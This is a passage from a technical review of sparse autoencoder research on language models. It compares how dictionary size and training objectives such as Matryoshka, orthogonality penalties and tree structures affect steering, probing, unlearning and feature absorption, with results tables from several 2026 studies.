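If many of an SAE's latents describe the input but have little effect on the output, testing a random selection of them will make the SAE look like a poor steering tool even if some of its latents work well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* with 90 SAEs of their own, each with 16k latents. The SAEs covered three language models, five SAE types and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820.

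They measured steering by the AxBench procedure and interpretability by SAEBench's automated test, then checked for every pair of SAEs whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's coefficient is 1 if the two rankings always agree, −1 if they always disagree and 0 if agreements and disagreements balance. Here it was 0.298, so the rankings agreed on roughly 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with a coefficient of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, and it disappeared at high L0.

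Wang and colleagues then looked for latents with a strong effect on output. For the model's next-token probabilities $p$, let

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

They amplified one latent at a time and recorded how much $C_k$ changed. With $k = 1$, the setting they preferred, $C_k$ is the negative logarithm of the most likely token's probability. If amplifying a latent raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.9, $C_1$ falls by about 0.59. They kept latents that produced large changes in either direction. They compared this method with the output score, an earlier measure by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov of whether a latent promotes the tokens associated with it.

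| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selection raised the steering score by a factor of about two or more. The paper reports that the new measure beat the output score by 52.52% on average, but the averages in this table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. The scores may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

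When only latents with a strong effect on the output were kept, Kendall's coefficient between an SAE's automated interpretability score and its steering performance fell to 0.08, which could not be distinguished from zero. This weakens the argument that larger dictionaries are better because their interpretability scores are higher. The result applies to larger SAEs only by analogy, since all 90 SAEs tested were the same size.

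Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that AxBench had underrated SAEs. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with 131k latents on layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B and did not vary SAE size. They used the tags people gave their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum, instead of automatic descriptions.

1. For each post, measure the share of tokens on which each latent fires, and treat a share above some threshold as a prediction that the post has a certain tag.
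2. Score how well each latent predicts each tag, with an F1 score adjusted so that rare and common tags are comparable.
3. Drop tags with too few posts and latents with a low output score, then keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.
4. Hold each chosen latent at a fixed value while the model answers 20 instructions, and choose the best value separately for each latent.

On several forums, the chosen latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which had scored about 0.6 on the same language model. A random sample of latents with Neuronpedia's descriptions scored close to the low AxBench results, so the improvement did not come simply from running the test differently. Removing the output score from step 3 changed little, and SAEs with low and high L0 did about equally well. Prompting still did better than the SAEs. The researchers could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with Llama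 Scope SAEs.

The comparison with LoRA is uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used Neuronpedia's descriptions, and did not run LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting clearly improved when they switched to the simpler tags, so LoRA might have improved too. But SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, so the simpler tags can't explain all of the SAEs' gain.

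The ratings also contain errors. In one example, steering with an "ornithology" latent produced a biography of Walt Disney as a small bird, but the judge scored it 0 on whether it included the concept.

Both 2026 studies improve the average partly by excluding some concepts. Wang and colleagues leave out concepts whose latents do little, and Jørgensen and Hansen keep only the 50 tags with the best matches. The results show that SAEs contain some latents that steer well, but they are less encouraging for someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept, because its latent may be among those left out.

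The same issue would affect any comparison of dictionary sizes. Suppose a larger dictionary adds thousands of narrow latents that barely affect the output. Its average steering score over randomly chosen latents could fall even if every latent that worked in the smaller dictionary had an equally good counterpart. The average over its best 50 latents could rise because there are more candidates. To show that larger dictionaries steer worse, researchers would have to choose the concepts in advance and put the same effort into finding a latent for each concept at every size.

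### Steering with groups of neighbouring latents

If a dictionary has split one concept into several latents, steering with only one of them may be too weak. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested a method based on this idea on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. The tasks were making text more positive or negative, making it less toxic, and controlling whether the model relies on its own knowledge or the prompt when the two conflict.

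Existing methods score each latent by how differently it behaves on examples of wanted and unwanted output, then combine the top-ranked ones. Liu and colleagues found that this ranking is unreliable. As they raised the number of latents from 100 to 1,500, performance usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell. They also kept the top 50 of 100 latents and replaced the other 50 with latents drawn at random from those ranked just below the top 50. Some of these new sets performed better than the original 100.

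One method takes highly ranked latents and adds the ones whose decoder directions are closest to them, even if the added latents have lower scores. It weights each added latent in proportion to its cosine similarity with the nearest highly ranked one. Combined with four existing ways of ranking latents, the method raised the average success rate in all 24 comparisons, typically by a little over one percentage point. The largest gain was on detoxification with Llama-2-7B, from 80.8% to 85.3%.

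The small but consistent improvement fits the idea that splitting spreads useful directions over several latents. But the experiments do not trace any group of neighbours back to a single latent in a smaller SAE, so the added latents could instead be near-duplicates or represent related concepts. If splitting is the reason, adding neighbours should help more in larger dictionaries, but none of the paper's four research questions is about dictionary size.

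The results also depend on how many latents the SAE method uses. In every comparison on Llama-2-7B, SAE methods that combined many latents beat a direction computed from the difference between average activations. In AxBench, where the SAE had to steer with a single latent, a similar direction beat the SAE. A dictionary that splits concepts across several latents would therefore do worse on a test that allows one latent per concept, but might not on a test that allows hundreds.

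### Unlearning dangerous knowledge

In 2024, Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove knowledge of biological weapons from a language model by holding related SAE latents at fixed values. Kantamneni and colleagues report that this unlearning method worked less well than existing alternatives, and that it was one of only two earlier negative results they knew of for SAEs on practical tasks. Like the other comparisons with baselines, this one doesn't show how the result depends on dictionary size.

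SAEBench's later unlearning test works similarly and does compare dictionary sizes, but the results depended more on the layer than on the size. With a larger dictionary, removing a subject as broad as biology may also require more latents than the test's fixed limit allows.

SAEs have done better at suppressing narrower behaviours. Wu and colleagues mention a case study in which SAEs were among the best available methods for stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. Regular expressions are easy to recognise, so a few latents may cover most cases.

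### How directly these tasks test the effect of size

Probing provides the most direct evidence, and it is mixed. Some single-latent scores fall as SAEs get larger in SAEBench and in Leask and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, but size had almost no effect in the 113-dataset study, which covered a much wider range of sizes. These results suggest that a single latent from a larger SAE is sometimes a worse detector, but they don't establish that larger SAEs are worse at probing in general.

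SAEBench tests unlearning with autoencoders of different sizes and shows no clear decline as size increases. The erasure scores that fall with size come from a different task, which does not involve the language model's output.

The claim that larger dictionaries make models harder to steer is mainly inferred from results on absorption, probing and erasure. AxBench changes the dictionary size only when it also changes the language model, while Wang and colleagues use only 16k latents and Jørgensen and Hansen only 131k. None of them tests whether a larger dictionary makes the same model harder to steer in open-ended writing. The closest comparisons of size involve short answers, and their results conflict. Chanin and colleagues' first-letter edits worked better with 16k latents than with 65k, but the larger of Chanin's pair of SAEs did slightly better on RAVEL.

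## What happens when the training objective is changed

Larger dictionaries might do worse because of the training loss or just because they have more latents. One way to test this is to change the loss while keeping the number of latents fixed, which should reduce or remove the decline only if the loss is responsible. Several groups have trained SAEs with new objectives, mainly to get better latents, and their results also provide this test. The most studied of these SAEs is the Matryoshka SAE.

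### Why a general latent keeps its cases

A Matryoshka SAE has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary one, but it has to reconstruct each activation several times, using more of its dictionary each time. For their largest SAEs, Bussmann and colleagues used the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536 latents. A training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes every latent, and BatchTopK keeps the strongest ones across the batch.
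2. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the first 2,048 latents and ignores the rest.
3. It does the same for each of the four longer prefixes.
4. Training adds up the five squared errors and adjusts the weights to lower the sum.

With $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of prefix sizes, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - \Big(b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i\Big) \Big\|_2^2$$

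plus a small term that revives dead latents. The first 2,048 latents affect all five errors, while the last 34,816 affect only one.

Suppose a latent for female words is among the first 2,048 and a latent for "Lily" is at position 40,000. If the general latent stopped firing on "Lily", the specific latent could compensate only in the last reconstruction. The other four reconstructions would lack the information that the name is female, so their errors would rise.

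The effect is easy to calculate for the earlier example, in which a parent feature appears alone on 10% of inputs and with one of three children on another 15%. Suppose the first prefix contains only the parent latent, the second contains all four latents, and each active latent adds 0.1 to the loss.

| | Clean latents | Full absorption | Slight hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, all four latents | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |
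| Error, parent latent alone | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.122 |
| Cost of active latents | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Ordinary loss | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.046 |
| Nested loss | 0.190 | 0.325 | 0.169 |

The ordinary loss favours absorption because it leaves out the second row. The nested loss includes that row, which makes absorption the worst of the three options.

But the clean solution isn't the best one either. In the last column, the parent latent also adds about 0.14 of each child, and the child latents correct for this when they fire. This is feature hedging, which happens because a short prefix acts as a small dictionary. The damage is mild here, because the parent latent's direction still has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true one.

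The protection also depends on training putting the general (parent) latent in an earlier group than the specific (child) latent. If both are in the same group, such as positions 2,049 to 6,144, they contribute to exactly the same reconstructions, and the nested loss does nothing to stop absorption between them.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. Parent latents in an ordinary SAE stopped firing when their children appeared, but those in the Matryoshka SAE kept firing, and its decoder columns matched the true features with only small errors. The loss was not the only difference between the two SAEs, because the researchers also adjusted the Matryoshka SAE's sparsity during training to match the true average number of active features. An SAE with full absorption would have an L0 below that average, so the adjustment may also have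 discouraged absorption.

On the TinyStories model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and its general latent for female names still covered both. In an ordinary SAE with only 1,000 latents, the general latent already missed these names. This example covers only one concept, but it shows that a large dictionary can have specific latents without damaging the general one.

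### Results on Gemma-2-2B

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using the same data in the same order as the SAEBench dictionaries. At 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAEs compare with BatchTopK SAEs as follows.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

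Both SAEs have the same number of latents, and the one with the worse reconstruction keeps its general latents almost intact. The drop of two percentage points also seems to have little effect on the language model, whose next-token loss at higher L0 was about the same with either SAE's reconstruction in place.

The Matryoshka SAEs scored well above the six other types on both erasure tests, SCR and TPP. On sparse probing they did best when L0 was low, and they beat BatchTopK at every L0 tested. Their automated interpretability scores were about the same as BatchTopK's. Computing five reconstructions made training take about 50% longer.

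### What happens as a Matryoshka SAE grows

As Matryoshka SAEs grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, they improved or held steady on almost every measure, while other types often got worse. Bussmann and colleagues averaged the scores over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160. SAEBench found that absorption grew slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which we would expect if some parent features fall into the same group as their children.

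The trend is the strongest evidence that size alone doesn't cause the decline, but differences in prefix size may exaggerate the improvement. The standard design puts 1/32 of the latents in the first prefix. If the smaller SAEs followed this design, their first prefixes had only 128 and 512 latents, compared with 2,048 in the largest. A dictionary of 128 latents has to hedge heavily, so some of the improvement could come from a longer first prefix.

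Comparing the prefixes of a single SAE avoids this problem, because the early latents stay the same as later ones are added. Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and compared its five prefixes, the smallest with 2,304 latents, with five separate BatchTopK SAEs of the same sizes. In early tests on layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, absorption stayed near 0.03 in every prefix but reached about 0.29 in the larger BatchTopK SAEs. The erasure results were less clear. SCR scores rose with prefix length in the Matryoshka SAE but hardly changed with size in the BatchTopK SAEs, so the BatchTopK scores showed no decline that the new loss could correct.

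The two types of SAE also differ in how much structure their latents share. The researchers trained meta-SAEs on the decoder columns of each dictionary. For the largest dictionaries, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK columns and 42% in the Matryoshka columns. As the dictionaries grew, the BatchTopK latents shared more structure, while the amount shared by the Matryoshka latents stayed roughly constant.

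### Where the advantage shrinks or disappears

Matryoshka SAEs show their clearest gains on Gemma-2-2B, and in SAEBench their advantage on SCR disappears on Pythia-160M. Bussmann and colleagues also tested SAEs on models trained only on chess and Othello games, where the true state of the board provides known features. Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other types up to an L0 of 150 and slightly worse above it. The researchers note that the chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so 150 active latents is a lot for it.

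Probing results are mixed as well. In the early tests on layer 8, $k$-sparse probing scores did not rise steadily with the length of the prefix. This is surprising because a longer prefix contains every latent of a shorter one, so the best latent for a task can't get worse. The cause is probably the step that selects latents for the probe, which ranks them by a simple difference in average activation. A larger dictionary creates more chances for a bad selection. The same problem could explain some of the decline that researchers measure in ordinary SAEs.

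In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained seven kinds of sparse dictionary on four models, with 12,288 latents and an L0 of about 128. They then probed the two language models on the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. The language scores below are AUCs. The image scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, averaged over six datasets.

| Model under study | BatchTopK, 1 latent | Matryoshka, 1 latent | BatchTopK, 5 latents | Matryoshka, 5 latents |
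|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| CLIP (images) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| DINOv2 (images) | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The Matryoshka SAE is slightly behind in all eight comparisons. The differences on language are tiny, and these models are much smaller than Gemma-2-2B, so the results don't contradict the earlier ones. But they suggest the nested loss improves probing only for some models or tasks.

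### What else the nested loss changes

Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the problems of large SAEs come from the training objective and are not fundamental. The size trend supports this conclusion, but the nested loss changes several things besides the incentive for feature absorption.

One of them is which latents fire most often. In the SAE with 36,864 latents, an average token activated 32 latents, and 22 of those were among the first 2,304. So 6% of the dictionary produced about 69% of the activations. In that respect, a large Matryoshka SAE resembles a small dictionary with many rarely used additions. This could help on an erasure test that removes 20 latents, because broad latents that fire often carry more of a concept, whether or not absorption has damaged them.

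The researchers also varied the loss itself, in SAEs with 65,000 latents trained on 200 million tokens.

| Change to the nested loss | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on the full dictionary's error | Next-token loss | Absorption, SCR |
| Three prefixes instead of five | Loss recovered | Absorption, SCR |
| Ten prefixes instead of five | Absorption, slightly | Loss recovered, interpretability |
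| Later groups can't influence how earlier ones train | Absorption at low L0 | Loss recovered, probing, SCR |

The first three rows fit the hierarchy explanation well. Weakening the pressure on early latents makes the SAE more like an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, with better predictions and worse general latents. Strengthening the pressure reduces absorption further. The variants also differed more at 65,000 latents than at 16,000, as we would expect if the pressure helps larger dictionaries more.

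In the last row, absorption improved at low L0 while SCR got worse, so reducing absorption is not enough to improve erasure. Early latents may need to adapt to later ones, perhaps so that the later latents can correct hedging in the early ones, but the experiment doesn't identify the reason.

ReLU SAEs had the most absorption in SAEBench, yet their SCR scores rose with size. Those scores started low, so they had more room to improve. Still, if absorption alone determined how erasure changes with size, the scores should have fallen.

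### Penalising latents that overlap

Other methods try to reduce absorption without prefixes, which helps separate the hierarchy explanation from the side effects of nesting. An absorbing latent contains part of its parent's direction, so their decoder columns overlap. OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025) penalizes high cosine similarity between decoder columns.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, also consider how the latents fire across a whole batch. For latent $i$, let $z_i$ be the list of its activations on every input in the batch, let $j$ be the latent with the closest decoder column, and let $\rho_i$ be their cosine similarity, or zero if that is negative. The penalty is

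$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i^2\,\big(\|z_i\|_2 + \|z_j\|_2\big)$$

In the earlier toy model, with a parent on 25% of inputs and one child on 5%, absorption lowered the L1 penalty. But over a batch of 100 such inputs, absorption raises the sum of the two norms, from 7.2 with clean latents to 7.6. The factor $\rho_i^2$ makes the difference much larger, because it is zero for the clean pair, whose directions are perpendicular, and 0.5 for the absorbing pair.

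Jin and colleagues prove that the sum of norms rises with absorption once absorption passes a threshold, and report that 88.1% of the absorbing pairs in their SAEs met this condition. The threshold depends on how strongly the parent fires without the child compared with what the child adds. At the median ratio they measured, about 82, the threshold is roughly 10% absorption. Below the threshold, slightly more absorption lowers the sum of norms, so preventing the mildest cases depends on the similarity factor, which the proof leaves out.

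All the methods were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The absorption and overlap columns are averages over five training runs. Overlap is the average cosine similarity between each latent and its closest neighbour.

| Method | Absorption | Overlap | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.035 | 0.0045 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.0061 |
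| C2R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.0226 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.117 | 0.0370 |

Among these four methods, those with less absorption score better on both erasure tests. Overlap predicts the scores less well, since the Matryoshka SAE has more overlap than OrtSAE or C2R but scores higher. OrtSAE and C2R have no prefixes, so their gains can't come from concentrating activity in an early group. This comparison is therefore the best evidence that absorption itself lowers erasure scores in large dictionaries.

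The comparison covers only four methods at one size. An ordinary TopK SAE breaks the pattern on SCR because it has more absorption than BatchTopK (0.268) but a slightly higher score (0.048). The ranking of OrtSAE and C2R on absorption is uncertain because the ranges for their five runs overlap. The paper's text states that C2R has the lowest absorption, but the Matryoshka SAE has the lowest in the paper's results.

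Jin and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty. As they raised it from 0.1 to 5, absorption fell from 0.193 to 0.059, while the language model's output stayed just as close to the original. At 10, absorption fell to 0.043, but the output began to diverge from the original. So reducing absorption doesn't have to make a reconstruction less useful to the language model. They measured usefulness by the model's predictions, not squared error, so the SAE's own training loss may still have risen.

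A bad dictionary can also have a low absorption score, so absorption alone is not enough to judge a new objective. When the researchers applied the penalty to all pairs of latents instead of only nearest neighbours, absorption dropped to 0.026, but overlap rose to 0.57 and the model's predictions got worse.

Absorption varies greatly between language models. In BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 100 at layer 20, it was 0.147 on Llama-3-8B but only 0.007 on Qwen3-8B, which left almost no absorption for a new objective to reduce. Qwen may represent first letters differently at that layer, but a large dictionary evidently doesn't produce much measurable absorption in every model.

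Longer training did not remove absorption either. With twice as much data, absorption in the Gemma BatchTopK SAE was 0.215, at the top of the range for the five shorter runs. This again suggests that absorption doesn't occur simply because training fails to reach a solution without it.

### Keeping a fixed core of latents

Reconstruction treats all parts of an activation alike, including parts that the language model barely uses. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, bring the language model's own predictions into the choice of latents. Starting from SAEBench's Matryoshka SAE with 65,000 latents, they repeated this cycle seven times:

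1. Score each latent in the smallest reconstruction by multiplying its activation by the effect that a small change along its decoder direction would have on the next-token loss.
2. Take each latent's 99th-percentile score across tokens, and keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total.
3. Copy the encoder rows of these latents into a new SAE, freeze them, and train everything else from scratch.

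The last two cycles had 197 latents in common. The researchers used these as a fixed core for new SAEs at several levels of sparsity. As a check, they also trained an SAE with 197 random encoder rows in place of the core. The activity of the random latents fell towards zero during training, while the selected latents remained in use.

SAEs with the selected core had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and did better on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without changing others. Their interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0. In the main version, core latents don't count towards the limit on active latents, so absorbing them no longer frees room for other latents. But results were broadly similar when the limit also applied to the core, so the exemption can't be the whole reason for the improvement. All these SAEs are the same size, and we don't know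 whether the core would help more or less in a larger one.

### Making a specific latent depend on a general one

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE by assigning many of the latents a parent. A child latent can fire only when its parent fires, so it can't fully absorb its assigned parent, because switching the parent off would switch the child off too. The method also adds a nested reconstruction loss, like a Matryoshka SAE's, and periodically moves dead latents to new parents.

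On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues compared Tree and Matryoshka SAEs with about 6,000, 24,000 and 49,000 latents. The Tree SAEs had less splitting, absorption and composition at the smallest size, but the two methods had similar results at the larger sizes. This suggests that the strict rule in Tree SAEs adds little benefit beyond that of the nested loss once the dictionary is large. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the researchers raised L0 in proportion to the number of latents. It also doesn't include an ordinary SAE at each size.

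At 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs had much less absorption than TopK SAEs and also reconstructed activations better. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but more absorption than TopK SAEs. Reconstruction quality therefore did not predict which method kept its general latents, even among dictionaries of the same size.

A parent latent can satisfy the rule by firing weakly on tokens unrelated to its own meaning, which allows its child to fire. In one Tree SAE, a latent for words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", had a child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent was only slightly active on those tokens, and its direction had little to do with politics. Cao and colleagues found another latent that fired on 20% of all tokens and had no clear meaning, so many unrelated latents looked like its children. They also report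 that Tree SAEs have many dead latents, which reduces the effective size of the dictionary.

### Whether separate training runs agree

If a new objective helps an SAE find the features that a language model uses, two runs from different random starts should find roughly the same ones. Choi and colleagues tested this with three runs of each method. They grouped the latents of one run into clusters by decoder direction, assigned the latents of the other runs to the nearest cluster, and compared the cluster sizes. For CLIP, an image model, the rank correlation between runs was 0.22 for Matryoshka SAEs with 12,288 latents and 0.95 for ConSDL, the researchers' own method.

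ConSDL has no learned encoder. For each activation, it searches for the best sparse combination of decoder columns, refits the strengths of the chosen latents without the sparsity penalty, and then updates the decoder. Another penalty discourages latents that fire together from pointing in similar directions. The low figure for Matryoshka SAEs shows that protecting general latents doesn't make the whole dictionary reproducible, at least on this model.

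However, dictionaries that agree more between runs can still lose general latents. When Choi and colleagues increased the dictionary for CLIP from 3,072 to 12,288 latents, ConSDL's latent for golden retrievers was replaced by six narrower ones, for things like fur, tails and puppies. Ordinary ReLU and TopK SAEs kept a latent with almost the same direction as before. Someone who wants to detect or remove "golden retriever" with a single latent might therefore prefer the ordinary SAEs, even though they are less reproducible. But the example compares only directions, so the latents in the ordinary SAEs could still have stopped firing on some golden retrievers.

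Choi and colleagues also found a decline with size that hierarchy can't explain. They made artificial activations from independent features, with no parents or children, and gave each SAE as many latents as there were features. The decoder columns of a TopK SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true directions at 3,072 features, but 0.18 at 12,288. ConSDL recovered the features almost perfectly at both sizes from the same data, so the TopK SAE didn't fail for lack of information. Replacing its encoder after training barely helped at the larger size, because the decoder columns were already wrong.

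This experiment shows that a standard encoder can perform poorly with a large dictionary for reasons unrelated to absorption. It doesn't show that the same failure lowers scores on Gemma-2-2B, because it increases the number of true features along with the dictionary, whereas that number stays fixed when two SAEs are compared on one language model. Fixing the encoder did not clearly help in practice, since ConSDL's probing scores on the two language models were no better than those of a BatchTopK SAE.
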